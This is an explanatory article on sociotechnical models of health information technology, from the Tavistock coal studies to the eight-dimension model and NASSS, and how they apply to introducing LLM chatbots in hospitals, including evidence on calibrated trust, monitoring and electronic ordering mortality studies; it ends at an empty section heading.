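# The sociotechnical framework for health information technology and its use with AI chatbots in care settings

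## What a sociotechnical view of technology in care is

A sociotechnical model treats a technology and its social setting as one system. The setting includes the people who use the technology, the work they do with it, the organisation that employs them and the rules that apply to them. In health care, researchers use such models to explain why the same software does well in one hospital and falls out of use in another, and to plan how to introduce new software, including chatbots. The models rest on the claim that a technology and its setting succeed or fail together. This claim is useful when it helps a hospital or care home foresee or avoid problems, since people can explain almost any outcome this way afterwards.

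### Health information technology and chatbots

Health information technology covers the software and equipment that store, move or act on information used in care. Examples include electronic patient records, which are the most familiar, and the programs doctors use to order drugs and tests. In *Health Information Technology (HIT) Adaptation*, Yen, McAlearney and colleagues (2017) adopt a definition that covers knowledge as well as data, with communication and decision making as its purposes. This definition is broad enough to include a chatbot, a program that people consult or talk with in ordinary language, by text or voice.

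Chatbots differ in where their answers come from. A scripted chatbot follows a dialogue that its designers wrote in advance. It might ask an older man each morning whether he slept and has taken his tablets, match his reply to one of a few expected answers, and then go on to the next question or alert a nurse. Because it can only give replies that its designers wrote, it cannot help him with anything they did not foresee. A retrieval chatbot searches a store of documents, such as a hospital's treatment protocols, and displays the passage that best matches the question, so its answer will be out of date if the document is.

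A generative chatbot writes a new answer to each question using a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate language. The LLM builds the answer piece by piece, each time selecting a likely continuation of the text so far. It can therefore respond to almost any question, however it is phrased, but its false answers can be as fluent as its true ones. Most current chatbots run on an LLM. Many also use retrieval, in which the program finds relevant documents and the LLM writes an answer from them. This keeps the answer closer to the hospital's own protocols, though the LLM may still distort them or leave out an important condition.

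Each design leaves some work to people. Someone has to rewrite the script when the clinic changes its routine, or remove outdated documents from the document store. Users of an LLM have to be able to recognise a bad answer. If nobody does this work, the result is a misalignment, which is a mismatch between two parts of the system, such as a tool and the data it depends on.

### The coal studies and joint design

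The sociotechnical idea is older than the electronic health record. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) dates it to 1949, when the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London had a project in the newly nationalised British coal industry. The mines had been mechanised, but productivity had not risen in step. Miners were leaving for factory work, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 percent.

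Eric Trist was a social scientist at the Institute, and Ken Bamforth, one of its trainee fellows, had been a miner. Their paper *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) became the founding text of the field. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had each worked a short stretch of coal and taken responsibility for the whole cycle of tasks. The longwall method broke up these groups by putting a much larger body of men on one long face with machinery. Managers divided the labour into one-man, one-task jobs and left coordination to supervisors, whose control, in Trist's account, became coercive.

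Bamforth had also reported an exception at the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work. Men in the Haighmoor seam had revived self-managing groups that exchanged roles and shifts, with more machinery than the old groups had. Accidents and absence were low there, and output was high. The regional coal board wanted no attention drawn to this and objected to any mention of it in the 1951 paper. Trist considered it the more important half of the story because it meant that mechanised work could be organised in more than one way.

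Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, later tested that idea quantitatively at two neighbouring pits. They compared two longwall faces in the same seam, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. Cutters earned by the yard and fillers by the ton, so neither lost pay by leaving a mess for the next shift. On the other face, which the researchers called composite, 41 men formed one team, shared their pay equally and rotated through tasks and shifts. Men on the conventional face spent 32 percent of their time there on work outside the main production tasks, mostly work that one group had created for another, compared with under 1 percent on the composite face. Men on the conventional face missed 20.0 percent of possible shifts, compared with 8.2 percent on the composite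 face. After an allowance for its poorer haulage, the conventional face produced 78 percent of its estimated potential, while the composite face produced 95 percent.

These large differences come from a tiny sample. Trist and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared only one face of each kind, and that the better conventional faces would outproduce the weaker composite ones. They took the result to settle the direction of the effect but not its size. The comparison also can't separate the effect of rotating jobs from that of shared pay, since the composite team had both. A second comparison partly addresses this, because it looked at two composite teams in the same pit with the same machinery and pay agreement. The team whose members moved more freely between tasks consistently extracted more of the available coal, though only by 2 to 3 percent, and when the workload rose, its absence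 rate held steady while the other team's climbed. Both comparisons are more convincing because the researchers had predicted, from an analysis of the work, which arrangement ought to do better.

Fred Emery, an Australian colleague of Trist's, gave the resulting principle its lasting form as joint optimisation, which holds that the designers of a workplace should design its social and technical parts together. Trist reasoned that the work needs both parts to turn an input into an output, but the technical part obeys the laws of nature while the social part consists of people with purposes of their own. Trying to perfect either one alone will therefore leave the whole worse than it could have been. For example, one machine might outperform another when specialists run it but fall behind when a mixed team does. Which machine is better then depends on who runs it, so a manager who buys the machine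 first and organises the work afterwards may never arrive at the best combination of machine and team.

Trist argued that economic performance and job satisfaction depend on the "goodness of fit" between people and equipment. This claim is weak unless someone can judge the fit before the results are known, because otherwise "poor fit" just means failure. The coal researchers did judge it beforehand, but later users of the idea have not always done so.

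Good results did not guarantee that the new arrangements would last. Trist judged that the 1950s studies had a negligible effect on industrial practice. His most instructive case is the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, where groups of weavers took charge of groups of looms from 1953. The first trials surpassed expectations, and the method spread through the mill. The non-automatic loomsheds later returned to the old methods. Training had lapsed, new middle managers knew little of the earlier work, and senior managers were focused on marketing. The automatic sheds kept both the method and their high performance.

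### How health informatics took up the idea

Trist thought hospitals were inherently sociotechnical, and the Tavistock researchers tried their ideas in a teaching hospital. They proposed that a group of nurses take joint responsibility for a group of patients, but doctors and administrators resisted. Health informatics, the study of information technology in health care, came to the idea separately. According to *Broadening the Socio-Technical Horizons of Health Informatics* (Georgiou and Whetton, 2010), the field began by applying computers to medicine and turned to organisational and cultural questions when researchers tried to explain why many early systems had achieved so little. By the end of the 1990s the word "sociotechnical" was appearing in the titles of papers, including the subtitle of *Patient care information systems and health care work* (Berg, 1999). *Implementing information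 systems in health care organizations* (Berg, 2001) argued that introducing an information system sets off organisational change that managers can steer but cannot specify in advance. Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh's eight-dimension model, the best-known sociotechnical model made for health information technology, followed in 2010.

Researchers disagree about how to study technology in this way. In *Studying technology use as social practice*, Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst (2011) blamed part of the poor record on researchers' common assumption that a technology has an effect that can be measured in one place and reproduced in another. They wanted more ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods watching how people use a system. Their earlier review of research on electronic records had found only 12 purely ethnographic studies, while previous reviews in the experimental tradition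 had covered more than 2,000. They did not want to abandon experiments, and doing so would be a mistake. Close observation can show how a system came to fail on a particular ward, but it cannot easily show that another week of staff training would have prevented the failure, because that requires a comparison with a ward where staff had the extra week.

Sociotechnical researchers have made related criticisms of their own field. Georgiou and Whetton quote the informatics researcher Enrico Coiera, who warned that sociotechnical thinking must help develop better systems, not only criticise existing ones. Yen and colleagues add that researchers disagree about what the components of a sociotechnical system are and have little guidance on how to evaluate one.

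### What counts as success

People sometimes disagree over whether a technology has worked because they measure different things. Yen and colleagues give the example of electronic records in the United States, where 59 percent of hospitals reported having at least a basic system in 2013. That figure counts hospitals with the software in place, but it doesn't show how much clinicians used its functions or whether patients did better.

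A finer vocabulary comes from implementation science, the study of how new practices get into routine care. Proctor, Bunger and colleagues (2023), in *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, work with eight outcomes, of which four matter most for a chatbot. Acceptability is how agreeable or satisfactory the people concerned find the tool. Feasibility is the extent to which they can successfully use it in a given setting, with the staff, time, equipment and network that the place really has. Reach, which Proctor and colleagues call penetration, is a fraction:

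reach = intended users who use the tool ÷ all intended users

When a hospital buys a tool for all its nurses, the denominator for uptake is every nurse in the hospital, not just the few who came to the demonstration. Sustained use is continued use in routine work after the pilot and its extra attention have ended. An evaluation also has to include benefit to the people cared for, such as fewer medication errors or less loneliness, which Proctor and colleagues class separately as a clinical outcome.

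A tool can do well on one measure and badly on another, as an invented example shows. A home-care agency gives its 200 care workers (the staff who provide daily care in people's homes) a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Sixty of them attend a demonstration and 54 say they like it, an acceptability of 90 percent among those asked. The chatbot runs on every work phone, so it is at least technically feasible. In the first month 50 workers use it, a reach of 25 percent. A year later 12 still do, or 6 percent, because visits are short and the agency does not pay for time spent looking things up. Medication errors have not changed. The agency could truthfully report that 90 percent of care workers at the demonstration liked the chatbot, even though it had brought almost no benefit to clients.

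Researchers most often collect the measures on which this invented tool does well. Of the 400 studies that Proctor and colleagues reviewed, 52.1 percent examined acceptability and 38.6 percent feasibility, but only 16.0 percent examined reach and 15.8 percent sustainability. Researchers can measure acceptability with a questionnaire at the end of a pilot, but to measure sustained use they have to go back a year later. Two-thirds of the studies were observational, and few tested whether success on any of these measures led to better health.

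### Four determinants, and what it means to trust a tool well

A determinant is a condition said to influence whether people use a technology and whether it does good. Training, support, trust and organisational context are common examples in research on health technology.

Training teaches the intended users what a tool does, how to operate it and where it goes wrong. Support is the help that continues once they have started, such as a technician who answers the phone, a colleague who knows the program or a supervisor who allows time for it. A care home can give an excellent first-day course and no help afterwards. Organisational context means the conditions of the workplace, such as leadership, staffing, routines, pay, culture and internal policy. The Ahmedabad weavers lost both their training and the managers who understood the scheme, so nobody can say which loss caused the harm. These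 effects are also hard to separate in hospitals, because a well-run ward tends to have good training, helpful colleagues and interested managers.

Poor preparation can also be mistaken for user error. *Sociotechnical attributes of safe and unsafe work systems* describes how organisations introduce technology without giving users enough training or any say, and how "human error" then arises from the mismatch between the technology and what people can do. An investigator who looks only at a nurse's mistake will recommend taking more care, when the remedy may be a better screen or longer training.

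Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a tool's output without checking all of it. It is the easiest of the four determinants to confuse with success, since a survey can record it alongside acceptability and a vendor can present a rise in it as a good result. Whether a rise is good depends on how reliable the tool is. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 98 of 100 questions about visiting hours but only 70 of 100 about drug interactions. A nurse who accepts every answer will accept 30 wrong ones about drugs, while a nurse who accepts none will avoid the chatbot's errors but get no use from it. A hospital should want calibrated trust, which matches the tool's reliability for the task at hand. In this example, a nurse with calibrated trust would accept the answers about visiting hours and look up the drug interactions.

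Over-reliance is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong and the user could have caught the error. If 20 of the 30 wrong drug answers contradict the medication chart in the nurse's hand, accepting those 20 is over-reliance, and training might prevent it. She has no means of detecting the other 10, so the hospital has to deal with them in another way, by improving the tool, having a pharmacist review the answers, or not using the chatbot for drug questions.

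## The eight-dimension model and where training, support, trust and organisation fit in it

The remedies for a chatbot's unreliable drug answers involve changes to the technology, the work of the ward and the hospital's policy. The eight-dimension model helps people distinguish such parts of the system and see how each affects the others.

Sittig and Singh (2010) developed the eight-dimension model in *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology* because they found earlier models too coarse. The four sociotechnical models of health care that had influenced them all treated technology as one thing. A researcher using such a model might conclude that doctors "struggled with the new technology" without learning what they struggled with. Slow ordering could come from old computers, a confusing screen or a list of terms that lacks the dose a doctor wants, and each needs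 a different repair. Sittig and Singh also thought that earlier models neglected monitoring a system once it is running. They therefore gave three dimensions to the technology, four to its setting and one to monitoring.

### The eight dimensions

Suppose a hospital gives its ward nurses a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, using an LLM and the hospital's own protocols.

The hardware and software dimension covers the computing infrastructure that runs an application, including computers, phones, the network, data stores and backup batteries. Users rarely think about it until it fails. In 2002 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had a four-day computer outage, and its technicians found that their diagnostic tools didn't work without the network. The nurses' chatbot depends on a wireless signal at the bedside and on remote servers that run the LLM. If either fails at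 night, the nurses need another way to look up a dose.

Clinical content is the information in the system, from test results and scanned images to the rules that trigger drug alerts. For the chatbot, it includes the protocols that the program searches, which someone has to keep current. Some of an LLM's statements about drugs come instead from its training text, and that information is stored in the same parameters that make the model work. A pharmacist can't delete an outdated dose from those parameters the way they would replace an outdated protocol, so it is hard to separate the LLM's content from its software.

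The human-computer interface is everything about the technology that users can see, touch or hear. When a doctor changes a dose, the software may have to cancel one order and create another, but a good interface hides this. The nurses' chatbot needs to show the source and date of each answer in type they can read while standing. The interface of a voice chatbot that telephones older people is mostly sound, so speaking speed and volume matter more.

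The people dimension covers developers, trainers and technicians as well as clinicians and patients. It also covers how a system helps its users think and how it makes them feel. In the example, it includes the nurse who asks about a dose, the pharmacist who writes the protocols and the engineer who sets up the search. Sittig and Singh place user training here, but warn that many apparent user problems come from poor design or faulty configuration.

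The workflow and communication dimension covers the steps staff take to get each patient the right care at the right time, and the messages they exchange. New software often doesn't match these steps at first, so either the software or the work has to change. A correct warning from the chatbot that a dose looks too high helps the patient only if the nurse who reads it can reach the doctor who prescribed the dose.

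Internal organisational features are the hospital's policies, procedures, working environment and culture. They determine whether nurses may use a phone at the bedside, who approves the protocols, and whether a nurse who reports a wrong answer from the chatbot is thanked or blamed. This dimension affects all the others, partly because the hospital's leaders control the money.

Sittig and Singh's dimension of external rules and regulations also includes outside pressures such as financial incentives and staff shortages. Their main American example was a 2009 law that made over $20 billion available to practitioners who became "meaningful users" of health information technology. A hospital that uses a chatbot has to follow privacy law and, in some cases, the rules for medical devices.

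Measurement and monitoring means regularly checking a system's effects, both intended and unintended. Sittig and Singh list four things to track: whether the system is available, how clinicians use it, whether care improves, and what else changes. For the chatbot, the hospital could record response times, the share of nurses who use it, and medication errors before and after it is introduced. It should also look for side effects, such as nurses no longer phoning the pharmacist about cases that need a pharmacist's advice.

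### Why the dimensions depend on one another

Sittig and Singh describe the dimensions as "not independent, sequential or hierarchical", so a project team cannot deal with the hardware first, then the content, then the people. Sittig and Singh imagine an ordering system that works on an adult surgical ward but fails on the nearby children's ward, which may have fewer computers, no weight-based doses and no doctor who champions the system. These shortcomings have their own causes. If a committee refused to buy mobile computers, for example, nurses have to leave their patients to process orders, and they fall behind. Someone observing the ward would see the nurses working slowly but might never learn that the committee's decision was the cause.

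Their research on real systems gives the idea firmer support. They examined more than 2,500 electronic alerts about abnormal test results and found that clinicians had never acknowledged 18.1 percent of the laboratory alerts and 10.2 percent of the imaging alerts. Timely follow-up was missing for 7 to 8 percent of the alerts, and this was unrelated to whether anyone had acknowledged them. Making the alerts more visible might therefore have led clinicians to read more of them without getting prompt care to more patients. Part of the problem was hospital policy on who was responsible for acting on a result.

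In another of their studies, clinicians took no follow-up action on almost 40 percent of results from stool tests for hidden blood. A configuration error had stopped the software from sending some of the results. The researchers judged that the error might have done no harm if the clinics had organised testing and ordering differently.

Sittig and Singh conclude that researchers cannot study each dimension separately and add up the findings, because a small change may have a small effect under some conditions and a large one under others. Suppose, for example, that a new data-protection rule requires an outside agency to approve every document before the hospital loads it into the chatbot. The hospital writes a procedure to comply, and staff who used to upload a revised protocol in minutes now fill in a form and wait. If the hospital revises 30 protocols a month and the agency can review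 35, the rule causes only a short delay. But if a change of drug suppliers then raises revisions by half, to 45 a month, the backlog grows by 10 a month, and after six months the chatbot is missing 60 revised protocols.

Nurses who have caught a few outdated answers stop using the chatbot, and the monthly report shows falling use. A manager who doesn't know about the backlog may respond with another training course, which would not update the protocols. The interface could limit the damage by showing the date of each protocol. If the rule also requires a secure government cloud, the hospital has to move the software and pay for hosting, perhaps with money it had set aside for support staff. By then the rule has affected all eight dimensions. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar chain at a real hospital,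 where a data-control rule led to late updates and lost users.

### Where the four determinants fit

Training belongs mainly to the people dimension, but it also depends on internal organisation because managers decide whether staff get paid time for it. The amount of training people need depends on the technology too. While developing a drug alert, Sittig and Singh found that the text did not fit its window, so clinicians would have had to learn to scroll sideways. They persuaded the person who maintained the text to change it, which made that training unnecessary.

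Too little training for one group can also create extra work for another. In *Health IT Safety*, Woods and Pestotnik drew on surveys and interviews with more than 290 frontline staff in three American hospitals to describe how poorly trained doctors relied on nurses to complete their orders in the computer, which led to overtime and contributed to burnout. A hospital that checked only whether orders were complete would have missed the extra work.

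Support also falls under two dimensions. The technician who answers a nurse's call belongs under people, and the decision to staff the telephone at night belongs under internal organisation. Organisations easily forget the second part. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton et al., 2017) followed six technology programmes in British health and social care for up to three years. Several of the organisations did not seem to recognise that they needed to budget for introducing and maintaining the technology as well as buying it.

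Organisational context fits under internal organisational features, though staff shortages and funding rules also come from outside the organisation. The label is too broad to guide action by itself, because different organisational problems need different remedies. One care home may have good leaders but nobody on duty at night who knows the chatbot, while another may have enough staff but punish anyone who reports a mistake.

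Trust is not one of the model's eight dimensions and is best seen as a result of them. A nurse's trust in a chatbot depends on whether its answers have been right, whether she can see their source and whether colleagues have had bad experiences with it. Two nurses with the same tool and training may still trust it to different degrees because their past experiences differ. Trust could be placed under the people dimension, which includes how a system makes its users feel, but this would encourage managers to treat distrust as a fault in the user.

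Seeing trust as a result also explains how it can go wrong. Evans (2026) points out that health professionals may trust an inaccurate AI prediction if its explanation seems satisfactory. The interface has then raised trust without improving accuracy. A hospital that wants calibrated trust should therefore measure how often nurses accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate is not enough, because nurses who reject 20 percent of answers may be rejecting wrong answers or good ones.

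People who distrust a tool stop using it and stop reporting its faults. Trust between people also matters. Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems*, interviewed 29 people connected with the AI projects of a large Canadian hospital and found that mutual trust between senior managers and frontline teams was among the conditions that helped. This kind of trust fits reasonably well under organisational culture. It differs from trust in a tool, and a survey with questions only about "trust in AI" may mix the two.

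### What other models add

Greenhalgh and colleagues built the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) from their six programmes and a review of 28 earlier frameworks. Its seven domains are the illness or condition, the technology, its value, the people who must adopt it, the organisation, the wider context, and adaptation over time. Researchers rate the questions within these domains as simple, complicated or complex. A complicated matter has many interacting parts but people can still work it out in advance, while a complex one is unpredictable and keeps changing. A tool is simple to support if it needs only brief instructions, complicated if it needs detailed training and perhaps a helpdesk, and complex if staff must adjust to a new professional role.

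The domain for the illness adds to the eight-dimension model, which has no obvious place for it. Greenhalgh and colleagues studied video consultations in several clinics. The clinics for young adults with diabetes and for cancer surgery came to hold about 20 percent of follow-up appointments by video, but the clinic for pregnant women with diabetes gave video up. Its patients usually saw several clinicians in one visit and carried their own paper notes, so a doctor on video did not have the notes. A team that looked only at the software would have expected similar results in every clinic.

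Across the six programmes, complicated ones were hard but possible to introduce, while those with complexity in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine. This claim is more definite than any in the eight-dimension model, but it rests on a few British cases, and the researchers who judged the complexity also followed the programmes as they developed.

*Advancing socio-technical systems thinking* (Davis, Challenger and colleagues, 2014) offers a model for any kind of work. It extends an older scheme by the management scholar Harold Leavitt to six linked elements: goals, people, processes, technology, infrastructure and culture. An external environment of regulation, finance and interested parties surrounds them. Making goals a separate element is useful when people want different things from a chatbot. Managers may want shorter calls to the pharmacy while nurses want fewer interruptions,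 and a tool could achieve one without the other. The model has no element for clinical content, so a team using it has to remember to ask who updates the protocols.

In a rare comparison of two methods, Davis and colleagues also used the six-element model to analyse the 1989 Hillsborough football stadium disaster and compared their results with those of researchers who had used Accimap, a method for studying accidents. Both analyses identified much the same main causes. The Accimap analysis gave more detail on individual actions and outside agencies, while the six-element analysis focused more on goals and culture, especially the authorities' preoccupation with hooliganism. In this one case, where the causes were already well documented, the choice of model affected the emphasis more than the diagnosis.

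Laura Damschroder and colleagues published the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) in 2009. It groups the influences on any new practice into five domains: the intervention, the outer setting, the inner setting, the individuals involved and the process of introducing the change. CFIR covers what happens inside an organisation more fully than the eight dimensions do. Its inner setting separates leadership engagement, available resources and access to knowledge, so the two care homes above would receive different descriptions. Its process domain covers planning, engaging people, carrying out the plan and reflecting on the results. However, CFIR was made for new practices of every kind and does not separate a chatbot's content from its interface.

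UTAUT, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, works at the level of the individual. Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues published it in 2003 to explain why people intend to use a technology and whether they then do. In simplified form, leaving out age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary, the theory amounts to two equations:

intention = a × expected benefit + b × expected ease + c × social influence

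use = d × intention + e × facilitating conditions

Researchers estimate the weights a to e from survey answers and records of use. Support enters as "facilitating conditions", a person's belief that the organisation and its equipment will support her in using the system, so a helpdesk she has never heard of would not count. The theory provides the weights that sociotechnical models lack, but these weights apply to intention and use, not to benefit for patients. A nurse who uses the system every day would therefore count as a success even if she relies on wrong answers.

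The technology-organisation-environment scheme is simpler than any of these and sorts the influences on an organisation's decision to adopt a technology under the three headings in its name.

| Model | Training and support | Trust in the tool | Organisational context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-dimension model | People and internal organisation | No separate place | Internal organisational features |
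| NASSS | Knowledge and support needed to use the technology | Whether people trust the data enough to act on them | Capacity, readiness, funding, routines and the work of implementation |
| Davis and colleagues' model | People and processes | No separate place | Goals, culture, processes and infrastructure |
| CFIR | Resources and access to knowledge | No separate place | Inner setting |
| UTAUT | Facilitating conditions | Absent from the original theory | Only as the user perceives it |

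Researchers disagree on where trust belongs, even within one model. *Digital Transformation in Health Care* (2026) uses the six elements of Davis and colleagues and places "fragile trust frameworks" under processes. Its propositions come from debate among its authors, who did not test them.

### Objections to the models

The eight dimensions have no weights, so they give little help to a manager who can afford only one improvement and must choose between better phones and another day of training. Defenders can reply that no fixed weights exist, because the value of training depends on the state of everything else. Greenhalgh and colleagues likewise doubt that anyone can firmly predict which elements will be critical in a given case, and they intend NASSS as a guide to conversation, "not as a checklist". But the manager doesn't need universal weights, only a ranking for her own hospital. She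 could make one by estimating, for each dimension, how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do and what it would cost to prevent. In the example of the 60 missing protocols, paying for faster approval would rank well above another training day. Singh, Ash and Sittig (2013), in *Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)*, took a step towards such priorities by planning to turn the dimensions into self-assessment guides.

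The list of dimensions can also reasonably change with the purpose of a study. Yen and colleagues left out external rules because they were studying factors within an organisation. *Sociotechnical Cross-Country Analysis of Contextual Factors That Impact Patients’ Access* (Moll, Scandurra and colleagues, 2024) added three dimensions to compare how patients in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden read their records online. Most of the differences between the countries were in one of the added dimensions, the health care system context. A hospital that has considered all eight dimensions may therefore still have missed something.

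The research that could be used to weight the dimensions is also uneven. *Application of a Sociotechnical Framework to Uncover Factors* (2025) reports that most digital health research has concentrated on users or on the tool itself. In *Characterizing Behaviors That Influence the Implementation of Digital-Based Interventions in Health Care*, Patel, Iqbal and colleagues reviewed 12 studies using the NASSS framework. They found that adoption was easier when training suited users' knowledge and the tool fitted well with existing work. They placed all their findings in four of the seven NASSS domains and none in the organisation domain, although they list organisational readiness among the main factors that helped adoption. The number of findings in each domain therefore depends partly on how researchers classify them.

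A more serious objection is that the models can explain any outcome afterwards. An analyst can always find something in one of eight broad dimensions to account for a chatbot's failure or success. Sittig and Singh suggest that their model might have predicted some of the difficulties in a British programme for shared patient summaries, had it existed at the time, but nobody can check this. Alami and colleagues found that every theme from their interviews fitted NASSS without a new domain, which may mean that NASSS is complete or that its domains are broad enough to fit any theme. Walker (2008), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, makes the related complaint that the precise meaning of "sociotechnical" often remains unclear.

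A model of this kind can be defended as a guide to where to look, with the testable claims coming from the people who use it. Davis and colleagues accept that their field has done too much of its analysis after the event and call for more predictive work. Greenhalgh and colleagues used NASSS while programmes were still running and shared a near-final version with colleagues on 10 others, who found it helpful, but this doesn't show that their forecasts came true. A proper test would require a team to write down its expectations before a rollout. It might predict that wards with no one assigned to update protocols will lose half their chatbot users within six months, while wards with such a person will not. If both kinds of ward lost users at the same rate, the team would have been wrong about that misalignment. The coal researchers of the 1950s worked in this spirit, and a hospital using the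 eight-dimension model could do the same.

Woods and Pestotnik object that the models are too complex to teach to frontline staff, and propose three domains instead: culture, process and technology. They applied these to eight hospital units and found that a unit with a good safety culture could still have unsafe software, and that central control of decisions slowed repairs to faults that staff had spotted. These findings are useful, but they do not show that the simpler model is better, because the researchers did not give staff both models and compare what staff understood or found with each. The three domains also contain 13 sub-domains. Woods is a principal of a firm with its own software for finding such problems.

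A simplified model with a single "technology" category also puts an outdated protocol and a weak wireless signal under one heading again, which is the confusion Sittig and Singh set out to remove. The project team can use the full eight-dimension model without teaching it to nurses, by asking them ordinary questions such as when the chatbot last gave a wrong answer and whom they told.

### Whether AI needs a new framework

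Cresswell, de Keizer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings* that AI developers keep relearning lessons already known in health informatics, and they cite past failures as examples. One team built an algorithm to predict a heart rhythm disorder, then learned from its prospective users that the information would not change their practice. IBM's Watson software for cancer care added to doctors' work and produced recommendations that they considered unsafe. Babylon Health's remote service in Britain drew many patients from outside the local area, which made it commercially unviable for local health organisations. In each case, someone using an older framework would have asked about need, workflow or funding. Because Cresswell and colleagues chose these cases knowing how they ended, the cases show that older frameworks can describe AI failures,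 but they don't show that using those frameworks would have prevented any.

The opposing case is about methods. *Toward a responsible future* (2024), which Sittig co-wrote, points to a lack of established ways to evaluate AI tools before and after deployment, including ways to monitor their performance and report harm. Sittig has kept his own model, though. *Recommendations to ensure safety of AI in real-world clinical care* (Sittig and Singh, 2025) applies the sociotechnical approach to AI and recommends that organisations involve everyone concerned and assess how the system performs. HealthITAnalytics' *New Healthcare AI Framework Incorporates Medical Knowledge, Values* describes a newer framework that its developers also call sociotechnical.

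The evidence from Alami and colleagues gives limited support for keeping the existing categories. Only four of the hospital's 87 AI projects had become part of its services. The interviews ended in July 2021, before chatbots built on LLMs were in general use, so we can learn little from them about how well NASSS covers a program that writes a new answer each time.

Bias is the strongest candidate for a new category. Patients, clinicians and health leaders consulted for *Implementing artificial intelligence in Canadian primary care* (2023) raised the potential for bias and inequity as one of four main themes. The eight-dimension model would split bias between clinical content, people and monitoring, so a team could work through all eight dimensions without checking whether its chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a second language. Teams could close this gap without a new framework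 by adding the check to their monitoring plan, but they would have to think of it themselves.

The existing dimensions are adequate for most other purposes, but hospitals have to do new work within them, most clearly in monitoring. A tester can check every reply of a small scripted chatbot, but can only sample an LLM's answers. Suppose a pharmacist asks the chatbot 50 representative drug questions and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be nearly 6 percent, because a chatbot with that error rate would pass the test about one time in 20. With 300 questions and no errors, the limit falls to about 1 percent. Either result applies only to the version she tested, so she has to test again if the supplier replaces the LLM. The hospital's contract should therefore require the supplier to announce such changes in advance.

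## What hospital record systems showed about context

The best-known evidence that a technology's setting matters comes from three American children's hospitals that replaced paper orders for drugs and tests with electronic ordering software from the same company, Cerner. The death rate then rose among one group of patients in Pittsburgh, did not rise in Seattle, and fell at Stanford. Many researchers concluded that the outcome depended on how each hospital introduced the software, which may be right, though the three studies support a narrower conclusion.

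### Three hospitals and their death rates

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to electronic ordering over six days in October 2002. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) tested whether the switch had reduced deaths among children transferred there from other hospitals for specialised care. The death rate rose from 2.80 percent in the 13 months before the switch to 6.57 percent in the five months after it. At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 children in the later group would have died, but 36 did. After the researchers adjusted for other factors linked to death, the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

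Seattle Children's Hospital switched to computerized order entry in 2003. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared death rates in its 20-bed intensive care unit for the 13 months before and the 13 months after the switch. The rate fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the first five months after the switch, the same period as in Pittsburgh, and again found no increase.

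Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford followed in November 2007. Longhurst and colleagues (2010), in *Decrease in hospital-wide mortality rate after implementation*, counted deaths among all patients except obstetric patients. Adjusted mortality was 20 percent lower in the 18 months after implementation, which they estimated could mean 36 fewer deaths. The confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 40 percent, so the true reduction could have been negligible or twice as large as the estimate.

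| Hospital | Patients | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Transferred children | 2.80% (39 of 1,394) | 6.57% (36 of 548) |
| Seattle | All intensive care patients (2,533 in total) | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Seattle | Transferred children in intensive care (284 in total) | 9.6% | 6.29% |
| Stanford | All inpatients except obstetric | 1.008 per 100 discharges, unadjusted (80,063 discharges) | 0.716 per 100 discharges, unadjusted (17,432 discharges) |

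### How the rollouts differed

Most of the suggested explanations for Pittsburgh's result involve delay. Before the switch, doctors could write orders while a sick child was still on the way. The new software accepted orders only after the child had arrived and been registered. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) describes the steps that followed. The doctor entered orders without working order sets, which are ready-made lists of the usual orders for a situation. A nurse then had to activate the orders, and the pharmacy had to review and process them before the nurse could collect the drug. The computers sometimes seemed to freeze, and the extra computer work took doctors and nurses away from the bedside.

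Pittsburgh reorganised its drug supply at the same time. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), the hospital closed the satellite pharmacy that served newborn intensive care, moved all drugs to the central pharmacy and required advance approval for emergency prescriptions. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) lists five changes, one of which was electronic ordering. Moving drugs to a more distant pharmacy could have slowed treatment even in a hospital that still used paper.

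Seattle introduced its system after Pittsburgh, so its researchers could find out what had gone wrong there. They visited Pittsburgh, talked to the clinical staff and corresponded with the hospital for months. Intensive care staff helped design and build Seattle's version, which had order sets for their unit from the start. Del Beccaro and colleagues also report that the Seattle hospital kept a way to obtain emergency drugs outside the system and urged doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. However, Leu, Morelli and colleagues (2013) report in *Systematic update of computerized physician order entry order sets* that Seattle created its 2003 order sets "opportunistically", through an ad hoc process.

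Stanford could draw on the experience of several earlier hospitals. Christopher Longhurst, who led the Stanford study, explains in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that the hospital's board tracked 32 indicators of the project. The team had included mortality because of Pittsburgh. After the switch, patients received urgent drugs, scans and laboratory tests sooner. Longhurst suspects that this saved lives, just as slower treatment may have led to deaths in Pittsburgh. Harm from medication errors, which hospitals usually buy such software to reduce, did not change significantly.

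### What the comparison can support

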